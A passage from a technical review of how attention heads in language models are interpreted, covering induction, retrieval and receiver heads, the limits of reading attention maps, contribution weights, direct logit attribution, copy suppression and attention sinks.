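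Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A head's function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the correct answer, and it is calculated without using attention weights.

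In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the rest, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Selecting heads by the induction stripe in their attention maps therefore tends to include heads that are also fairly good at carrying function vectors.

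When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with their averages, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did for random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

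The ranking was different on the older measure, the difference in loss. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. So part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from using one name for two abilities.

Sparing the top function-vector heads may bias the comparison. A head that does an abstract form of induction, such as the month-and-animal matching above, may score highly as a function-vector head, and its contribution then counts against induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider the related possibility that function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They doubt it mainly because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal for few-shot accuracy. However, a low induction score means only that a head has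 no strong stripe on random tokens, so these heads could still be doing more abstract matching.

In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow through checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had strong induction scores early on and then lost them, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. But the induction stripe would also fade if a head kept its old function and added new ones, because its attention would then spread over more kinds of position.

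Induction heads are still important for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that removing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences that can be predicted only from earlier parts of the prompt. A model of 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. The stripe in the attention maps of induction heads looks the same whether a task depends on those heads heavily or hardly at all.

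A head's attention map can stay exactly the same even when the head stops contributing. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an ablation that sets the head's mixture of values to zero without changing its queries, keys or softmax, so the head keeps its attention pattern but writes nothing.

### Retrieval heads in long documents

An induction head needs a repeated token to match on. A question about a long document may share few words with the passage that answers it, so the model must find the passage some other way. In the standard test, called needle in a haystack, the experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One common needle is a recommendation that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park when it's sunny.

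Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch the needle. As the model generates each token of its answer, they check where each head's largest attention weight falls. If it falls on a token inside the needle, and the model is generating that same token, they count the token as copied by the head. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g the set that the head copies, then:

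retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Each head's final score is its average over about 600 tests per model, which combine three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten depths at which the needle is hidden.

Very few heads do this often. Depending on the model, 45 to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and only 3 to 6% scored above 0.1, Wu and colleagues' threshold for a retrieval head. The same heads tended to keep this role after further training. Individual heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its chat or long-context versions, but below 0.1 between unrelated model families.

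The score is more informative than a heatmap because it uses the model's output as well as the attention pattern. But it records only that the head attended to a token when the model generated it, and another head may have supplied the token. The score may also fail to separate retrieval from induction. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can attend to "sandwich" in the needle because "sandwich" followed the same words there. That would count towards the head's retrieval score even if a different head had found the needle.

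The masking experiments therefore provide most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues disabled the top-scoring heads in a new set of needle tests. Masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50%, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. With a few of the strongest heads masked, the model retrieved only part of the needle, for example the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it made up fluent answers such as going to the beach.

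Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks other than needle-in-a-haystack tests. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it reduced scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported results, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On reasoning benchmarks, masking retrieval heads hurt performance when the model wrote out its steps but hardly affected it when the model answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers rely mostly on knowledge stored in the model's weights, whereas written reasoning has to refer back to the question.

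In the same study, when an unmasked model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token. An analyst who has already identified a model's retrieval heads can therefore use their attention maps to tell these two failures apart.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same score and treats retrieval heads as a target for optimization to improve long-context models. The experiments by He and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, described earlier, give less support to the view that only a few heads carry out retrieval, because the final lookup depended on earlier steps elsewhere in the model. The retrieval score identifies heads that perform the last step, and masking those heads would break retrieval even if many other heads had helped prepare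 it.

### Receiver heads in long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and most of the text they attend to is their own. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether attention maps can show which sentences in that text matter. The study used 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

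A token-level map of such a text is too large to read, so they averaged the weights between each pair of sentences. For each head, they then calculated how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, ignoring pairs fewer than four sentences apart. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others concentrate it on a few sentences. They ranked the heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values stand out, and called the top-ranked ones receiver heads.

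The ranking is reasonably stable. Kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with kurtosis on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to pick the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. However, the correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, which means much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. The sentences that received the most attention were plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work. Calculations received little attention, although they were the most common type of sentence.

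Bogdan and colleagues then tested whether the favoured sentences affect what follows. In the first test, they compared 100 continuations of the model's reasoning from just before a sentence with 100 from just after it. They counted only continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. In the second, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in the model's later predictions. The attention that a sentence received from receiver heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its later effect in the first test and 0.19 in the second. Even the larger correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks.

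Sentences that check earlier work were among those that received the most attention from receiver heads, but they had a relatively small effect on the final answer in the resampling test. A model may well attend to a check that only confirms what it had already concluded.

The three methods revealed different things about one solution, in which the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. The receiver heads' attention divided the solution into sensible stages, such as the conversion and the later checks. Blocking attention linked the early decision to recheck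 the 20 with the later sentences where the model noticed and explained the discrepancy.

Ablating receiver heads gave a modest result. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing 128 receiver heads made no significant difference, and neither did removing 128 other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for the others, a gap well within the margin of error. The gap was significant only with 512 removed, more than a quarter of the model's heads, when accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the others. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model doesn't depend on a small group of them the way needle tests depend on retrieval heads. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long solutions may give the model many chances to recover from errors.

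A sentence's position also affects its score. Each token distributes a total attention of 1, so later tokens spread it over more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But tokens tend to attend more to nearby sentences than to distant ones, and a late sentence is close to everything that follows it, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. Their exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated the results, but they did not fully correct for it.

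*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses attention scores from receiver heads to pick out the key sentences in reasoning by a smaller model of the same family, treating high-scoring sentences as influential. The correlations of about 0.2 support this only as a rough tendency across many sentences. For any particular sentence, resampling or blocking attention is a much better test, though collecting attention weights takes far less compute.

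## Does a large attention weight mean that much information moves?

The attention that receiver heads gave to a sentence only weakly predicted that sentence's later influence. One possible reason is that an attention weight only scales a projected value vector. A head's output also depends on the length and direction of those vectors, so even a large weight moves almost nothing if the vector is very short.

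### The worked example with vectors

In the "Rainy Paris streets" example, the weights were 0.70 for "Paris", 0.20 for "Rainy" and 0.10 for "streets". Suppose that the residual stream has only two entries and that the projected value vectors are (−0.1, 0) for "Paris", (3, 0) for "Rainy" and (0, 4) for "streets". The head's output is then:

0.70 × (−0.1, 0) + 0.20 × (3, 0) + 0.10 × (0, 4) = (0.53, 0.40)

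| Source | Attention weight | Weighted vector | Weighted length | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | (−0.07, 0) | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| Rainy | 0.20 | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| streets | 0.10 | (0, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.36 |

"Paris" has 70% of the weight but contributes least. Its contribution (last column, formula below) is slightly negative because its vector points in the opposite direction to the vector for "Rainy" and cancels a little of it. The attention map would show one bright cell, at "Paris", although nearly all of the head's output comes from the other two words.

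The example is extreme, since the vector for "Rainy" is 30 times as long as the one for "Paris". Whether attention maps mislead in practice depends on how much vector lengths vary in real models.

### Length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector a_ij p_j, where p_j is the projected value vector at position j. They applied this measure to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages.

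Within an average head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean, which is far less variation than the factor of 30 in the example. But for the separator token [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to have the shortest vectors for it. The correlation was −0.34 for the [CLS] token that opens each text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens and punctuation received very large weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short.

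For ordinary words, then, the attention weight is a noisy but unbiased guide to weighted length, while for separators it badly overstates that length. The syntactic heads described earlier often attend to a separator when they have no direct object or determiner to find, so a map of such a head can show many large weights that move little information.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight, so rarer words had longer vectors but received hardly more attention. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. An attention map therefore does not show most of the difference between how BERT treats "the" and how it treats a rare noun.

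Their second experiment used a system that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked a German word by either the largest attention weight or the largest weighted length, and compared the choice with human word alignments. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. For comparison, two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which received large weights but had short vectors.

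These figures are for aligning German words with the English word that the system has just read in. The layer with the longest weighted vectors was also the best layer for this task, so an analyst could have found it without human labels. For aligning German words with the English word about to be produced, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83.0%. Long vectors show that a layer writes a lot, but not that it writes the information an analyst is looking for.

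### Direction

Lengths can't reveal cancellation. If a head adds (1, 0) from one word and (−1, 0) from another, both weighted lengths are 1 and the output is zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the output. Their measure follows from the equation for the output in two steps. Start with the sum:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij p_j

Take the dot product of both sides with o_i, then divide by the squared length of o_i. The left side becomes 1, and the right side becomes a sum with one term for each source position:

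1 = Σ_j c_ij, where c_ij = a_ij (o_i · p_j) / ‖o_i‖²

Each c_ij is a contribution weight. For "Rainy", the dot product of (0.53, 0.40) and (0.60, 0) is 0.318, and the squared length of the output is 0.441, which gives 0.72. Contribution weights add up to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative or greater than 1. Since a dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, c_ij also splits into three factors:

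c_ij = a_ij × (‖p_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, p_j)

A token's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight, the relative length of its vector and how well that vector aligns with the output. Reading an attention heatmap as a picture of contributions means assuming that the last two factors are the same for every token.

In a second version of the measure, o_i is the combined output of all heads in the layer, and the contributions add up to 1 over all heads and positions. This makes heads comparable, because a head with a tiny output has tiny contributions, even though each row of its attention map still adds up to 1.

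Contribution weights ignore the part of each weighted vector that is perpendicular to the output. Suppose the weighted vectors from two words are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The output is their sum, (2, 0), and each word contributes exactly half. But removing the first word would leave (1, −2), which is longer than the original output and points in a different direction. The contribution weights don't count the second entries because they sum to zero, even though each word has a large effect on the output by canceling the other's second entry.

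### Do contributions pick out the tokens that matter?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure by deleting tokens. For each head, they scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and later ones. They set the projected value vectors of the top-scoring tokens to zero at every layer and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. If the scores are good, deleting the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and deleting the bottom ones should raise it only a little.

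They compared four scores on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: raw attention weights, weights multiplied by vector length, the same product divided by the length of the layer's output, and contribution weights without their sign. On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. Results on web text were similar. On question-answering and word-prediction tasks, Llama-3.1-8B kept its accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to delete.

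The main tests excluded attention sinks from deletion because deleting them does disproportionate harm. The researchers identified sinks as tokens whose vectors pointed almost exactly the same way as the start marker's. In a further test that allowed sinks to be deleted, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the largest contributions degraded them more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which rank tokens without meaning above those with meaning. But more damage is supposed to indicate a better ranking in this test, so attention weights did better here. The experiments support contribution weights as a guide to which ordinary words matter, but not to everything the model depends on.

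The method of deletion also favors scores that include vector length, because setting a vector to zero does little if the vector was already short. This is reasonable if the question is how much a head moves, but it makes the test less independent of the scores it evaluates than it appears.

### How far off is an attention map?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculated how much of the variance in contribution each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B. They did this separately for the first position, which is usually a sink, and for all later positions:

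| Factors multiplied together | First position (%) | Later positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8 | 45 |
| Attention weight and relative length | 16 | 58 |
| Attention weight and alignment | 61 | 83 |
| Relative length and alignment | 73 | 2 |

All three factors together would explain 100% of the variance, because their product is the contribution. For later positions, attention is the best single factor but explains less than half. Alignment alone explains only 3%, but attention multiplied by alignment explains 83%. A word contributes a lot when it has a high weight and its vector points in the output's direction. The figures for mathematics problems were almost the same, at 46% for attention alone and 86% for attention with alignment.

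Alignment depends partly on attention, because a word with most of the weight pulls the output towards its own vector. In Llama-3.1-8B this effect was weak overall, with a correlation of 0.15 between the logarithms of the two factors.

An attention map greatly overstates how much the first token contributes. On average, the first token of a text received 71% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B but made only 14% of the contribution. The paper prints identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a mistake. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63% and 24%. The first token can still be useful despite its small contribution, and the next section explains what its vector does.

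### From the written vector to the prediction

A contribution of 0.72 measures how much of the head's output came from "Rainy", but not how that output affects the prediction. Direct logit attribution estimates that effect. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before the final softmax. The model computes it as the dot product of the final residual stream with r_y, the token's vector from the final matrix. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP.

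A head's term splits further by source position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this form to compare the influence of different parts of a prompt. Through one head, position j changes the logit of token y at the last position T by:

a_Tj (p_j · r_y)

The formula leaves out the rescaling of the stream before the final matrix. Suppose the vector r_y for "glisten" is (1, −1). "Paris" then changes the logit of "glisten" by −0.07 through the example head, "Rainy" by +0.60 and "streets" by −0.40, for a total of +0.13. "Streets" contributes 0.36 to the head's output, yet it makes "glisten" less likely. The two signs can differ because the sign of a contribution weight depends on the rest of the output, while the sign of a logit effect depends on the word being predicted.

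*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines direct logit attribution with attention maps to study a model that fills a grid with digits, as in Sudoku. One head's attention map shows that it attends to digits already placed in the middle columns. Direct logit attribution shows that the head lowers the logits of those digits and raises the logits of digits that are still missing. The attention map alone can't distinguish a head that rules digits out from one that copies them.

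### Reading vectors as words

An analyst can also multiply a vector by the whole final matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens, without choosing a token in advance. This is called the logit lens when it is applied to the residual stream between layers. *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) applies it to the values inside attention heads and introduces a tool that draws the results as a graph.

To check where the method works, they first took 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 medium answered correctly and compared the top 50 tokens for each head's output with the top 50 for the output of the whole attention layer. The two lists shared no tokens unless the output matrix W_O was applied. With W_O, the overlap generally increased in deeper layers before dropping near the end. The values before W_O are in a different coordinate system, so value vectors can sensibly be read as words only after W_O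 projects them. Even then, only the few heads with the longest output vectors shared many tokens with the layer's output.

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the graph of one layer shows a vector from the position of "Japan" whose top tokens closely match the answer, "Tokyo". The two heads with the longest outputs in that layer are labeled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" read from the stream rises from below 1% before the layer's attention to 25% after it. An attention map would show only that some heads attended to "Japan".

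The graph also revealed a head with the opposite effect. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". A head in layer 10 attends to "Mary" and draws mainly on the vector from that word, but its output ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary. The model still predicts "Mary" with a probability of about 93%.

Katz and Belinkov present these graphs as a way to find hypotheses quickly. They made no interventions, and their tool shows only the strongest connections because they assume those matter most.

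### Copy suppression

Heads that lower the score of a correct answer seem pointless until one looks at other text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

1. Earlier layers tend to repeat words from the context, so by layer 10 the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next word.
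2. The head forms its query from this prediction. The query matches the key at "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head attends from "and" to "love" because the model is about to predict "love", not because the two words are related. The attention map would look the same if the head were copying "love".

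McDougall and colleagues tested the last two steps on the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts its own logit among the ten that the head lowers most. When the head gave a large weight to a token in web text, that token's logit was among the ten most reduced 78% of the time. To test the QK circuit, they built a query from the vector that represents a prediction of one token and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token 95.7% of the time. Queries built from a token's input representation matched much less well. This counts against the possibility that the head simply matches similar vectors, which arises because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its input and output vectors.

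They then replaced the head with a version that could only suppress copies. At each position, it read only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each it kept only the part of the vector that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. This version reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities. That is an unusually complete account of a single head on general text, though it leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained. They also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there.

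It isn't settled why models develop suppressing heads. One suggestion is that they correct earlier heads that copy too readily. But in the small models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copying head and a suppressing head in the same layer attend to the same tokens and have opposite effects. The suppressing head can't be responding to the copying head's output, because the two run in parallel. It seems instead to make small adjustments to the combined result.

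### The same attention with a different effect

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed suppressing heads through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model should predict the name that occurs once. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name. The researchers picked the head in each finished model whose removal most weakened the preference for the correct name, then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints:

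| Model | Checkpoint | Attention to second mention of repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | Step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| | Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| | End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410 million parameters | Step 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| | Next measured step | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| | End of training | 0.336 | −2.10 |

In the smaller model, attention rose by only a tenth between step 3,000 and the end of training, while the effect on the logit grew more than fourfold. In the larger model, attention fell by more than half over the last interval and the effect grew more than eightfold. Someone comparing attention maps from these checkpoints would conclude that the head in the larger model had become less important. (Some of the growth may reflect changes in the final matrix rather than in the head.)

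Dahiya and Blondin also confirmed that the finished heads matter. In the smaller model, the correct name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.79 on average, and replacing the head's output with an average reduced this lead by 2.66. The model still preferred the correct name on 78% of prompts, so other components contribute too.

### Writes that later layers erase or ignore

Direct logit attribution assumes that everything a head writes reaches the final matrix unchanged. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) showed how this assumption can fail in a small four-layer model. One head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction, which together removed about 91% of it. Removing the first head's output from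 the input to those six heads' values prevented most of this erasure, so the six heads were reacting to what the first one had written.

Direct logit attribution counts the original vector and its removal as two separate effects. For example, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and by this method the first-layer head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated passages in place of the sentence. Its apparent support for "bottom" stayed the same, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. Four other heads with large apparent effects lost them in the same test. The study covers one head in one small model, and it is not clear how common such erasure is.

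Vectors can also matter in ways that a direct measure leaves out. If a later head reads a vector and transforms it, multiplying the vector by the final matrix gives a list of words that has little to do with the vector's function. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls the result an illusory interpretation and recommends multiplying first by the later head's OV matrix, which requires knowing which head that is. Other vectors affect where a later head attends, and no list of output words describes that role.

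Direct measures also tend to give more credit to late layers, whose outputs pass through fewer remaining layers. In a model examined in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 components with the most credit from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% when the same was done in the earlier half.

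Finally, later layers may not use a large vector. In the two-entry example, suppose the final matrix and every later head and MLP respond only to the second entry of the stream. "Rainy" contributes 72% of the head's output, but all of it is in the first entry, so it has no effect on the prediction. Everything the later layers use from that output comes from "streets", which has an attention weight of 0.10.

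## Why does so much attention go to the first token and to punctuation?

In many attention maps from language models, one column is bright from top to bottom and the rest is nearly dark. The bright column usually belongs to the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads giving this marker an average weight above 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

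These heads can't get information about the text from the marker. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so its residual stream holds no information about later words.

### The separator in BERT

Clark and colleagues described a similar pattern in BERT. Heads in early layers often attended to the opening token [CLS], heads in middle layers to the separator [SEP], and heads in deep layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. A typical segment had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] 1/64 of the total.

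Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", meaning that a head does nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. The direct-object head, 8-10, is consistent with this, since it attends to separators when processing words other than nouns. There is evidence against another possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of the segment for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly over the segment when they update [SEP], but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] tokens.

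They also measured how much a small change in each attention weight affects BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention had very little effect on the error. They took this as support for the no-op explanation.

However, this gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, which never happens in a softmax. If only a_ij changes, the head's output changes in proportion to the projected value vector p_j. [SEP] usually has a short vector, which is enough to make the gradient small. The test therefore shows that [SEP] itself contributes little, but not what would happen if the same attention went to other words.

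### Why softmax leads to sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head at the last position of a 1,000-token text gives every token a score of 0. Each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 projected value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token's score is raised to 9.1, it gets 90% of the weight and the other 999 tokens share 10%. The head then adds very little, provided that the first token's projected value vector is short.

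The first token's score also sets a threshold for the other tokens. If one word has a score of 12, it gets 94% of the weight and the first token's share falls to 5%. The head can therefore add almost nothing on most inputs and still pass on information from a strongly matching word with little dilution.

Removing the first token from this softmax would do much more harm than you would expect from its short vector. In the example without a strong match, the weights on the other 999 tokens would grow tenfold. This matters for software that saves memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term "attention sink", showed that models perform poorly with such a window unless the software also keeps the first few tokens. The paper also compared two 160-million-parameter models and found that the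 ordinary one needed several initial tokens to remain stable, while the one trained with a dedicated sink token in every sample needed only that token.

### How the first token becomes a sink

In many models, the residual stream at the sink contains a few enormous numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls them massive activations and reports some 100,000 times larger than other values. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in two fixed entries of the stream, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the text.

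Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined how these numbers lead to high attention and small output in Llama 3 8B:

1. From an early layer onwards, the first token's residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens.
2. Before a head reads the stream, the model rescales it. The huge entries survive this step, but all the others shrink towards zero.
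3. The resulting key is short, yet it points in much the same direction as the queries of other tokens, so the score is high.
4. The value is also short, so a large attention weight on the first token adds little to the head's output.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the start of this process to a single entry in one MLP's input. When that entry is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the MLP produces massive activations. At the end of the process, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that setting one entry of the sinks' keys to zero removed most of the attention to them.

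A prompt that repeats a single token can test this explanation. In Mistral and Llama models, every copy has the same residual stream as the first token, including its massive activations, so the copies should share the attention. As predicted, the sink on the first token disappeared. GPT-2 XL adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, so its copies are not identical, and 62% of its heads still gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

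*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes, however, that no single mechanism produces all attention sinks, because each component it identified in GPT-2 is unnecessary in some other model that still has sinks.

### An idle state or a brake on mixing?

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows what an idle state might look like. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the start marker had the shortest value vector in their example and the apostrophe had the longest. They compare the head to an if-else statement that changes the stream as little as possible by default.

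One proposed benefit of having so many idle heads is that they help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Each attention layer mixes these vectors, and after many layers they can become so similar that the model loses the distinctions between them. A head that attends mostly to a sink, such as the first token, gives less weight to other tokens and so slows the mixing.

Their mathematical argument gives an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect the final vector at another position. The limit adds up all the paths information can take through the layers, weighting each path in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If sinks halve the weight on ordinary tokens in every layer, the product for a path that moves to a new position in each of ten layers falls by a factor of about 1,000. Deeper models and longer texts have more opportunities for mixing,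 so by this argument sinks should be stronger in both.

To test the effect directly, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they left out the start marker, but some of the extra spread could come from general damage to the model. In a small model that always had the marker in training, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

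The training experiments are more convincing. They compared models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same total amount of text but with different sequence lengths. Almost no sinks formed with 128-token sequences, and sinks generally became more common as the sequences grew longer, although the models reached comparable losses. The increase with size in the Llama 3.1 family also fits the prediction, though those models differ in both depth and number of heads.

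The idle-state and over-mixing explanations are compatible. The idle state describes what an individual head does when it finds no match, and over-mixing explains why training favours many such heads. The effect of sequence length is evidence for over-mixing in particular, because the need for an idle state doesn't by itself explain why sinks are almost absent at 128 tokens.

### Do sinks actively suppress other words?

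Both explanations work if the sink's vector is close to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that its direction matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' vectors, which had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another.

The positive cosine means that the vectors of ordinary words share a direction. If a head gives small weights to hundreds of irrelevant words, the differences between their vectors mostly cancel out, but the shared part accumulates. The sink's vector points partly the other way and could cancel this shared part.

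Suppose that each word's vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.2, with the cosines just given. The head spreads the weight that doesn't go to the sink evenly over many words:

| Sink's share of attention | Length of head's output | Part in the words' shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.09 |

The output is shortest when the sink has 75% of the attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found in Llama that the output is shortest when the sink has less than full attention, and they present this as evidence of suppression. But a sink vector of the same length at right angles to the shared direction would also produce a minimum, at 83%, so the position of the minimum alone can't show that the sink opposes the words.

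Their intervention is stronger evidence that the first token's value vector has a function. They gradually shrank the vector in layers 2 to 30 and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, but it should have changed little if the vector had no function.

When the sink's vector was set to zero, heads with short outputs also began to point in the words' shared direction. This is partly because the output is then a weighted sum of only the words' vectors, which will usually point roughly where most of them do.

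### Which observations separate the explanations?

The rise in perplexity is evidence that sinks write something important, but it doesn't show that they work by suppression. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations lead to nearly constant terms in attention's output, which act as biases. Later layers may rely on these terms even if they don't cancel anything, in which case removing them would also raise perplexity. Changing the sink vector's direction while preserving its length would be a better test of suppression.

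*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) supports a more passive role for the first token. Its experiment set the token's value to zero, either in all heads or only in heads that gave the token more than 75% of their attention. The paper concludes that in the heads above that threshold, the value carries no useful meaning and mainly absorbs spare attention. This need not contradict the results from Llama-3.1-8B, where the intervention also covered heads that gave the first token a moderate share of their attention. Removing the value may be harmless in a head that attends to almost nothing else, but matter in heads that combine it with values from other words.

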